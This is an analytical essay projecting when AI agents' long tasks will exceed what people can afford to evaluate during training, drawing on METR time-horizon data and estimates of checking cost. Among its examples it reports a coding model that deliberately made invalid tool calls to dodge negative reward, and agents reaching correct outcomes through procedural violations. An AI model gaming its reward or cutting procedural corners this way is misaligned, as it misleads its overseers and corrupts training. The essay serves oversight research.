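# When AI agents' tasks will become too long for people to evaluate

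## What is being projected

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running commands, reading the results, editing files and deciding what to do next until it stops or runs out of time. Developers train agents partly on human judgements of their work. The tasks that agents can finish have been growing longer at a roughly exponential rate, while people still read and check work at about the same speed as before. If this continues, the human evaluation needed for training will eventually exceed the developer's budget for it, in money or in skilled hours. The crossover date is the date when this first happens.

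*MirrorCode* is a benchmark in which an AI agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The research organisation Epoch AI developed it with METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours and for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Gotree is open source, so the original code may have been in the model's training data, and some of the success may be memory. Scoring took almost no human effort because hidden tests could compare the new program's outputs with those of the original. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests.

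Suppose gotree had never existed. A laboratory asks for such a toolkit, the agent delivers it overnight, and somebody has to score it. They could try a few commands, read the 16,000 lines, or go through everything the agent did in those 14 hours. Agents already do work of this kind outside benchmarks. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own code from one interface framework to another, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed the early automatic checks but still needed careful review, according to Lin in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

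### How judgements become reward

The full record of an agent's attempt at a task is a trajectory. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, write it as a sequence

τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_N, a_N)

in which each a is an action, such as a command, and each s is what the agent observes, such as the output of the command before. The agent's written reasoning and its final result belong to the record too. These sequences get long. An agent that Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce research papers averaged about 733 turns per paper.

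Feedback-based training turns human judgements of attempts into a number, the reward, and then adjusts the model so that it earns more of it. The classic version runs like this:

1. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer keeps the attempts.
2. People score some of the attempts, or rank several attempts at the same task.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores. It takes in a task and an attempt and gives out a number, so it can score attempts that no person has looked at.
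4. The first model makes fresh attempts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the first model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

OpenAI made this recipe standard with InstructGPT, the system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI hired 40 people through the contracting platforms Upwork and Scale AI and trained the reward model on their ratings. They judged written responses to prompts. No step in the recipe requires the attempt to be short, but the second step gets more expensive with every page the evaluator has to read.

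Algorithms in current use add to the count of judgements. Many of them compare attempts at the same task with one another, and what drives the update is how far an attempt stands above or below its group. In simplified form, for n attempts with scores Q₁ to Q_n, the advantage of attempt j is

A_j = Q_j − (Q₁ + … + Q_n) / n

If four attempts at a task score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their mean is 0.5. The last attempt is 0.3 above the mean, and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour in that attempt by an amount that depends on this difference. Every attempt in the group therefore needs its own score, from a person or a substitute for one.

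For coding agents, the stand-in is often a set of automatic tests. *Sandman* (2026) describes infrastructure for this kind of training. Each task includes a description of a software issue, a copy of the code from before the fix, and tests. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them to a clean copy of the code in a separate sandbox, and runs the tests. The result becomes the reward. People write the tests beforehand, and the same tests can then score thousands of attempts using only computing time, without anyone reading the agent's work.

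The crossover date matters for software largely because tests fall well short of capturing everything people want from the work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for real issues in those projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' own inconsistency. Some rejections were about style and project standards, but in others the patch broke other code or did not fix the issue. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise after comments, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025, so the share may well be different now. Still, the gap between passing tests and being good enough to merge appeared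 even on small jobs, for which the human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average.

### Checking the result and checking the route

Who checks is one question, and what they look at is another. An outcome check covers the final result only. A trajectory check covers how the agent got there as well. The maintainers in the METR study made outcome checks, since they saw patches and not the agents' steps. Software can do the same. Liu and colleagues have a language model grade each reproduced paper, with the score

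Q = J(Ĉ, K)

where J is the judge model, Ĉ the code that the agent hands in and K a marking scheme. The actions a₁ to a_N do not appear in the formula. Two agents that submit the same code get the same score, however they came by it.

How much this leaves out depends on the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) defines "corrupt success" as reaching the correct end state through violations of procedure. It measures this by multiplying the ordinary success score by six further terms, four for the integrity of the procedure and two for the quality of the interaction, so a single failure brings the result to zero. On retail and airline tasks, 76% and 78% of a Mistral model's successes involved at least one violation, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The stricter score also changed which model ranked highest.

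Not every violation matters, though. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined trajectories with perfect outcome scores and found many breaches of the agent's instructions. In one frequent but minor breach, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. Skipping a confirmation before changing someone's booking is more serious, but an outcome check misses both as long as the database ends up in the right state.

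Training makes the blind spot worse, because a model learns to exploit whatever the reward fails to cover. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an example in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions, and the training system used to discard any attempt that contained an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. These attempts left no finished work to grade, so the pattern was visible only in the model's actions.

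Trajectory checks are also useful for training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, explains that a single score after several hundred decisions does not give the learning algorithm information about which decisions helped and which hurt. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reviewed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks and found that, in both training and evaluation, outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by building denser signals from the intermediate steps. Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about outcome feedback. They expect users of longer-running agents to give less frequent but clearer feedback, because they will be looking at a complete piece of work. That seems right about whether the user got what they wanted, but it does not help with the broken tool calls.

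A trajectory check includes the outcome check, so it takes at least as long, and usually much longer. The crossover date for trajectory checks is therefore no later than the one for outcome checks, and probably much earlier. The projection is mainly about trajectory checks.

### Three limits on human evaluation

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described the problem before today's agents existed. It gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy and whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both. The paper uses the term "scalable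 oversight" for the problem of objectives that take too long to evaluate often, and says designers should make good use of the limited oversight available. One of its proposals is to show the agent its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and let it learn which of the quicker signals predict the reward on the rest.

The term has since broadened. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both senses together, the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour at all. A projection has to separate these two problems, and also separate the time evaluation takes from the money it costs, which gives three limits: turnaround, cost and competence.

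The turnaround limit concerns a single trajectory, which may take longer to check than the training schedule allows. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a project that trains a model to do machine learning engineering, a training step took 97 minutes on average when the trainer waited for every attempt in the batch to finish, and 51 minutes when it did not. In *Transect* (2026), a study done at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues analysed an agent's run on a machine learning research project. The agent and the sub-agents it launched generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Assuming, for illustration, three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, reading all of it once would take 650 hours. Reading only one line in a hundred would still take six and a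 half hours, longer than seven of the faster training steps.

This limit is more flexible than it looks. A trainer can keep updating the model from finished attempts while the slow ones wait for their scores. If the developer uses a reward model, human scores need not arrive within the training step, since they can improve the reward model later. The drawback is that late scores describe an earlier version of the agent. Jackson and colleagues keep their whole cycle to about five hours partly for this reason, so that the model in training is the same, or nearly the same, as the one that produced the data.

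The cost limit applies to all the trajectories together, and it can bind even when turnaround is not a problem. As another illustration, suppose each check takes ten minutes and a training run produces 100,000 attempts. Each score would come back well within a training step, but the checks together would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's full-time work. Turnaround can also be a problem when cost is not. A trajectory that takes 40 hours to check costs a week's wages, which a developer would hardly notice, but even a reviewer who began at once and never slept would return the score 47 of those faster steps late. Hiring more people would get through the 17,000 hours of checking sooner at the same total cost, but it would do little to speed up the single 40-hour check unless someone could divide it up.

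Developers already plan around the cost limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that human oversight of every action in training will be too expensive for very powerful future models, even if people, with help, can still tell whether a given action is acceptable. It proposes giving most of the checking to cheaper AI judges, though it acknowledges that these will be less accurate than the oversight they replace and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

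An evaluator reaches the competence limit when they have enough time and money but still cannot tell good work from bad. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly classes mistakes that come from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and the inability to evaluate hard tasks well as fundamental. Its reason is that people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and extended time.

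The projection covers turnaround and cost because both can be calculated from hours of work. It leaves out competence, which depends on how hard the work is to judge, and a task's length is a poor guide to that. Most reviewers may be unable to evaluate a three-line change to encryption code or a short argument in an unfamiliar field. Even experts lack a firm standard for some work. Pilditch and colleagues remark that it is unclear what success looks like in research tasks, because "doing good science" is a fuzzy notion. In cases like these, people become unable to judge the work long before they become unable to afford the review.

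A little evidence suggests that expert judgement can be unreliable even on short work. METR took 47 human-written patches that software projects had already accepted and slipped them into the maintainers' queue. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them.

METR attributes this partly to taste, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the same patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, and they worked without their usual automated checks. This suggests inconsistent judgment more than an inability to see flaws, but the judgments were inconsistent even though specialists were reviewing changes of a few lines.

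The competence limit can also arrive late. Cursor's three-week migration is enormous but mostly routine, and a competent engineer with enough months could probably establish whether it is correct. Help also delays the limit. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks that specialists can do but that unaided participants and the language models of the day could not, and let the participants chat with an unreliable AI assistant. Together they did substantially better than the model alone, and better than the people alone. As long as evaluators remain competent, time and money determine whether people can evaluate a task, and the crossover date is the relevant projection. If the competence limit comes first, that date is too late, because a developer can keep paying for human scores well after they have stopped being very informative.

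## How fast agents' tasks are getting longer

Projecting how long agents' work will take to check requires a measure of task length that is comparable between an agent from 2023 and one from 2026. METR's time horizon comes closest. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. The trend across successive models gives the time the horizon takes to double. An error in the horizon shifts the whole projection by a fixed number of months, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every year projected.

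### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Others take a working day or more. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, by writing custom code for a graphics processor. The measurement works like this:

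1. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length.
2. Each agent attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

With logarithms to base 2, the curve is

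p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two numbers the fit produces for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

As an illustration, suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up. The task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours, and the failed attempt does not count. Suppose also that an agent's results on many such tasks give h = 8 hours and β = 0.6. The curve then predicts these success rates:

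| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

Success reaches 80%, or odds of four to one, at ln 4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below h. That is about a fifth of eight hours, or 97 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap can be wider for individual models. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

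An agent with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A training algorithm that compares attempts at the same task learns nothing when every attempt earns the same score. Developers therefore have a reason to train on tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and those lie nearer the 50% horizon than the 80% one. This makes the 50% horizon the better guide to the length of tasks people must check during training, though a customer deciding what to delegate would care more about the 80% horizon.

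### The series and its doubling times

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The table shows the horizons of some later models. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the others come from the larger task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. They predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, so they may be somewhat off.

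| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

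METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. If the suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon will be too high by a similar factor, and the slope will hardly change.

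On the January 2026 suite of 228 tasks, the long-run doubling time is still about seven months, but the recent doubling times are shorter than on the old suite. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, compared with 165 days on the old suite. Since 2024 it is 89 days, compared with 109. METR published no interval for either since-2024 figure.

Much of the change came from re-measuring the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

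In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every four months. As an illustration, the next table extends each rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a 167-hour task, a month of full-time work.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019 to early 2025) | 3.4 times | April 2028 |
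| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| About 4 months (UK AI Security Institute) | 8 times | May 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | January 2027 |

The fastest and slowest rates put this milestone 15 months apart, and the gap would widen for longer tasks. Four months seems the most reasonable central estimate. The seven-month figure depends heavily on models from before 2023, which were not trained as agents, and the 89-day figure is based on a few models over a short period.

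### Where the old suite stops working

The fit needs tasks that the agent fails. If an agent completes nearly every task in the suite, the data show that its horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it. Opus 4.6, for example, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

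This noise could shift the projected dates by months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach a working month about five months later than the table shows if Opus 4.6's true horizon was five hours, and about ten months earlier if it was 66 hours.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, the part of the curve that matters most for the crossover date. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR successfully timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the other 26. This is mostly because a professional has to give up several days for a single measurement and may fail at the end. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks driving the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less.

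METR responded on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. Longer tasks raise the maximum horizon the suite can measure, but as long as their lengths are estimates, errors in how people estimate multi-week projects will make the measured horizon wrong too.

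### How much the statistics can change

The human times have attracted most of the criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people it timed are a very small and biased sample. The sample is small. Excluding the tasks that take only a few seconds, the 2025 results rested on 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded. How much any errors in the human times affect a projection depends on whether they are the same for short and long tasks.

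If METR's times are all too short by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, because every horizon is multiplied by that factor and the line on a logarithmic scale moves up without getting steeper. If the factor grows with task length, the doubling time is shorter. Suppose a task recorded as length t really has length c × t^γ, with γ above 1. Each horizon h then becomes c × h^γ, and a doubling time of D becomes D / γ. With γ = 1.2, for example, a task that METR records as 16 times as long as another is really about 28 times as long, and a doubling time of four months becomes 3.3 months.

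*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, blog post, 29 November 2026) tests how much uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. The re-analysis allows for failed attempts, tasks with only a few attempts, and tasks that no person completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because tasks look shorter than they are when only successful attempts are counted. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the crossover date by about five months if the doubling time is four months.

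One possible bias that would change the slope remains untested. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, their fast times would make long tasks look too short, γ would be above 1, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. The author also says that AI wrote practically all the code for the re-analysis, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

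The same mechanism may explain an odd result in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too low for the easier issues in particular, which would exaggerate how much longer the hard issues take and make progress look faster.

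Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, look at the curve itself. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replace that assumption with a flexible function f, estimated from 228 tasks and 26 models:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the particular AI, and β and f are the same for all of them. On data held back from the fitting, their models predict success better than METR's formula. The estimated f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one, so a model can move from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with a small gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain, although both are tenfold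 increases.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result is a reason to be cautious about the fastest doubling times. GPT-4 was at 3.5 minutes in 2023, GPT-4o at about five or six minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour in early 2025. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 therefore include the easy stretch, which the models of 2026 are well past, so part of the speed of those trends may be a one-off.

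*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more general objection to every measure of AI ability, which is that a step of one unit need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. This is a serious problem for judging whether AI is "really" improving exponentially, but less of one here, because the time a person needs to check work depends on how long and complicated the work is. Hours are the right unit for that purpose, whether or not they measure intelligence evenly.

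### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have success criteria that software can test. Most paid work is messier. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that agents do worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they were improving at a similar rate on both. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on tests, which is consistent with the rejected patches in its maintainer study.

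The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

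OpenAI warns that researchers choose which tasks to hand over and that their choices change as the models improve, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The success rate could rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn which tasks suit the agents. It could also understate the models' improvement if researchers start handing over harder tasks.

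Two success rates are just enough to draw METR's curve. As a rough illustration, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research work was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, not far from the benchmark's. But both horizons are far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February.

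Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the 80% horizon and finds a much bigger gap. He puts the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, so the gap is widening.

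The OpenAI figure already allows for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests or by faulty tools, because Naam raises the agents' success rate to account for them. Such failures shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. The agent in the worked example has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of 97 minutes. If 15% of its jobs now fail for reasons unrelated to their length, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon drops to about 20 minutes. Its 50% horizon drops only to 5.3 hours. An 80% horizon in a messy workplace therefore partly measures how often people give bad instructions, which a better model may do little to change.

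The two-point curves for OpenAI show the same pattern. On them, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The 80% figures are extrapolated far below the shortest task in the data, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he reached that number only after an upward adjustment. But the curves suggest that the slow growth Naam found and the fast growth on METR's chart can both be real.

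A second part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues tested issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. OpenAI's estimates presumably describe people who know the company's code, though it is unclear how the estimators thought about this. Dividing Naam's factors of 33 and 41 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 8 times. Naam puts the difference in speed at up to ten times and argues that the gaps are too large for it to explain, and he is right that some of the gap remains. But his benchmark figures are partly projections, because the horizons for models that METR has not measured are converted from scores on Epoch AI's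 Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

For open-ended work the gap may be larger still. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the research questions from two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, but neither result suggests that agents can be trusted with week-long research projects.

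The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. If the horizon for real tasks in a given setting is an eighth of METR's, the crossover date for that setting comes three doublings later, or a year later if each doubling takes four months. A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by using the lengths of the tasks it trains on and taking only the growth rate from METR.

### Whether growth is accelerating

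The estimates so far assume a constant doubling time. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to unpublished results, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). Anthropic's own index of benchmark results has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the growth of horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months before October 2025 would have fallen to a little over two months.

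METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and says that faster growth in computing power does not account for it. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would make its rate faster than the field's.

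The wider field shows less of a change. According to the iXBT report, OpenAI used an internal version of Epoch AI's index to estimate frontier progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling time of 4.3 months and 16.4 points means 3.7 months. This is a modest acceleration, if it is one at all, since the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

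Part of the disagreement is about which models to count. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. The unreleased models matter more for the crossover date, because a developer has to evaluate a model's work during training, months before anyone outside can measure the model.

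Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can verify the answers, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR notes the same limitation in Anthropic's index. Tasks that software can score need little human checking, and those that people must check may be getting longer at the slower rate. A sensible range for the doubling time therefore runs from about two months, if Anthropic's pace is general and lasts, to seven months, if the work that people have to judge follows the older trend.

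### Human hours are not running time

A time horizon of 12 hours means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the agent needs. People often misread it as the length of time the agent can work. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer steps and can often write code in one go. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a task that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. With 40-hour weeks, that is between 6 and 49 hours of human work for each hour the agent ran.

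An agent can also run for much longer than its time horizon. Rodriguez mentions Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, but METR put the 50% horizon of that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two hours. An agent can run for a long time because it is slow, keeps retrying something that does not work, or has a job made up of many small pieces. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays for each researcher every day measures how much the agents run, not how long any one task is.

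METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other, as when debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. It deliberately excludes jobs made of many small, separate pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. The dependence between parts makes long tasks harder to check, since a reviewer who looks at one part may not be able to tell whether it is right without knowing the rest.

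A third quantity, the length of the transcript, depends on how much the agent writes while it reasons, how much output its tools print, and how many sub-agents it starts. Two agents could solve the same eight-hour task with transcripts that differ tenfold in length, and an agent that fails may leave a longer transcript than one that succeeds. Newer models might produce shorter transcripts for the same task if they make fewer mistakes. The time horizon alone therefore does not determine how long it takes to check an agent's work, whether a person has to go through the whole transcript or checks only the result, which may not require opening the transcript at all.

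## How long people take to check an agent's work

Checking a 12-hour task might take a person ten minutes or several days. The checking ratio, r, compares checking time with task time, and the checking exponent, α, describes how checking time grows as tasks get longer. There is much less evidence on r and α than on time horizons, especially on α.

### The ratio and the exponent

If a task takes a skilled person L hours, and checking an attempt at it takes c hours, the checking ratio is

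r = c / L

An evaluator who needs two hours for an eight-hour task has a ratio of 0.25. For longer tasks, the simplest assumption is a power law,

c(L) = c₀ × (L / L₀)^α

where c₀ is the checking time for tasks of a reference length L₀. If α is 1, a task four times as long takes four times as long to check, and r stays the same. If α is 0.5, it takes only twice as long, and r halves. If α is above 1, r rises with length, and eventually checking a task takes longer than doing it.

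As an illustration, suppose that an eight-hour task takes two hours to check. Different exponents then give these checking times:

| Task length | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 4.5 hours | 6.7 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9 hours | 20 hours | 42 hours | 77 hours |
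| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 32 hours | 126 hours | 500 hours | 1,500 hours |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of three for a week's work and by a factor of nearly 50 for a year's work. Errors in r and α therefore matter about equally for the tasks agents do now, but errors in α matter much more once tasks take months.

Two timed checks on tasks of different lengths are enough for a crude estimate:

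α = ln(c₂ / c₁) / ln(L₂ / L₁)

If checking takes two hours for an eight-hour task and 20 hours for a 167-hour task, α is about 0.76. If the second check should have taken 40 hours, α is 0.99, so a twofold error in one measurement accounts for most of the difference between checking time that falls relative to task length and checking time that does not. The estimate is even more sensitive over a narrower range of lengths. Between a one-hour task and an eight-hour task, the same error changes α by 0.33.

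The estimate also assumes that reviewers are equally thorough at both lengths. A reviewer could get through a month's work in ten minutes by only skimming the summary. If reviewers get less careful as the work gets longer, their measured times will give a low α, even if the time needed for a reliable score grows in proportion to the length of the work.

The ratio also depends on whose working time the review is compared with. An issue in METR's own code that would take a contractor ten hours to fix would take a maintainer, who is 5 to 18 times as fast, between about half an hour and two hours. If a maintainer reviews the fix in 30 minutes, r is 0.05 relative to the contractor's time and between 0.25 and 0.9 relative to the maintainer's. METR's time horizons are in contractor-like hours, so a projection that uses them should use the smaller ratio. The larger ratio better reflects the burden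 on the maintainer, who would spend up to nine tenths as long reviewing the fix as writing it.

### Reading everything

The obvious starting point for a trajectory check is the time it takes to read the trajectory. For N tokens, w words per token and a reading speed of v words a minute, that is

reading time = N × w / v

Pilditch and colleagues analysed a research run of almost 13 million tokens. At 0.75 words per token and 240 words a minute, reading it all would take about 40,600 minutes, or nearly 700 hours, which is four months of full-time reading. (The earlier figure of 650 hours assumed a slightly faster reader.) Both conversion factors are assumptions, and the reading speed is probably too high, because agents' records are full of code, file paths and numbers, which people read more slowly than prose.

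The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents' work accounts for 89% of the tokens. At the same reading speed, a reviewer would need about 75 hours to read the main agent's share, and between seven and eight hours, or about a working day, to read the average sub-agent's share.

Wages are only one reason nobody would read all of this. Much of the run was routine. Pilditch and colleagues found mostly operational work and manuscript production, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. Someone reading from the beginning would spend weeks on material with no bearing on whether the research was good. They would also finish too late. If time horizons double every four months, the agents in use would be handling tasks twice as long by the time the reader reached the end.

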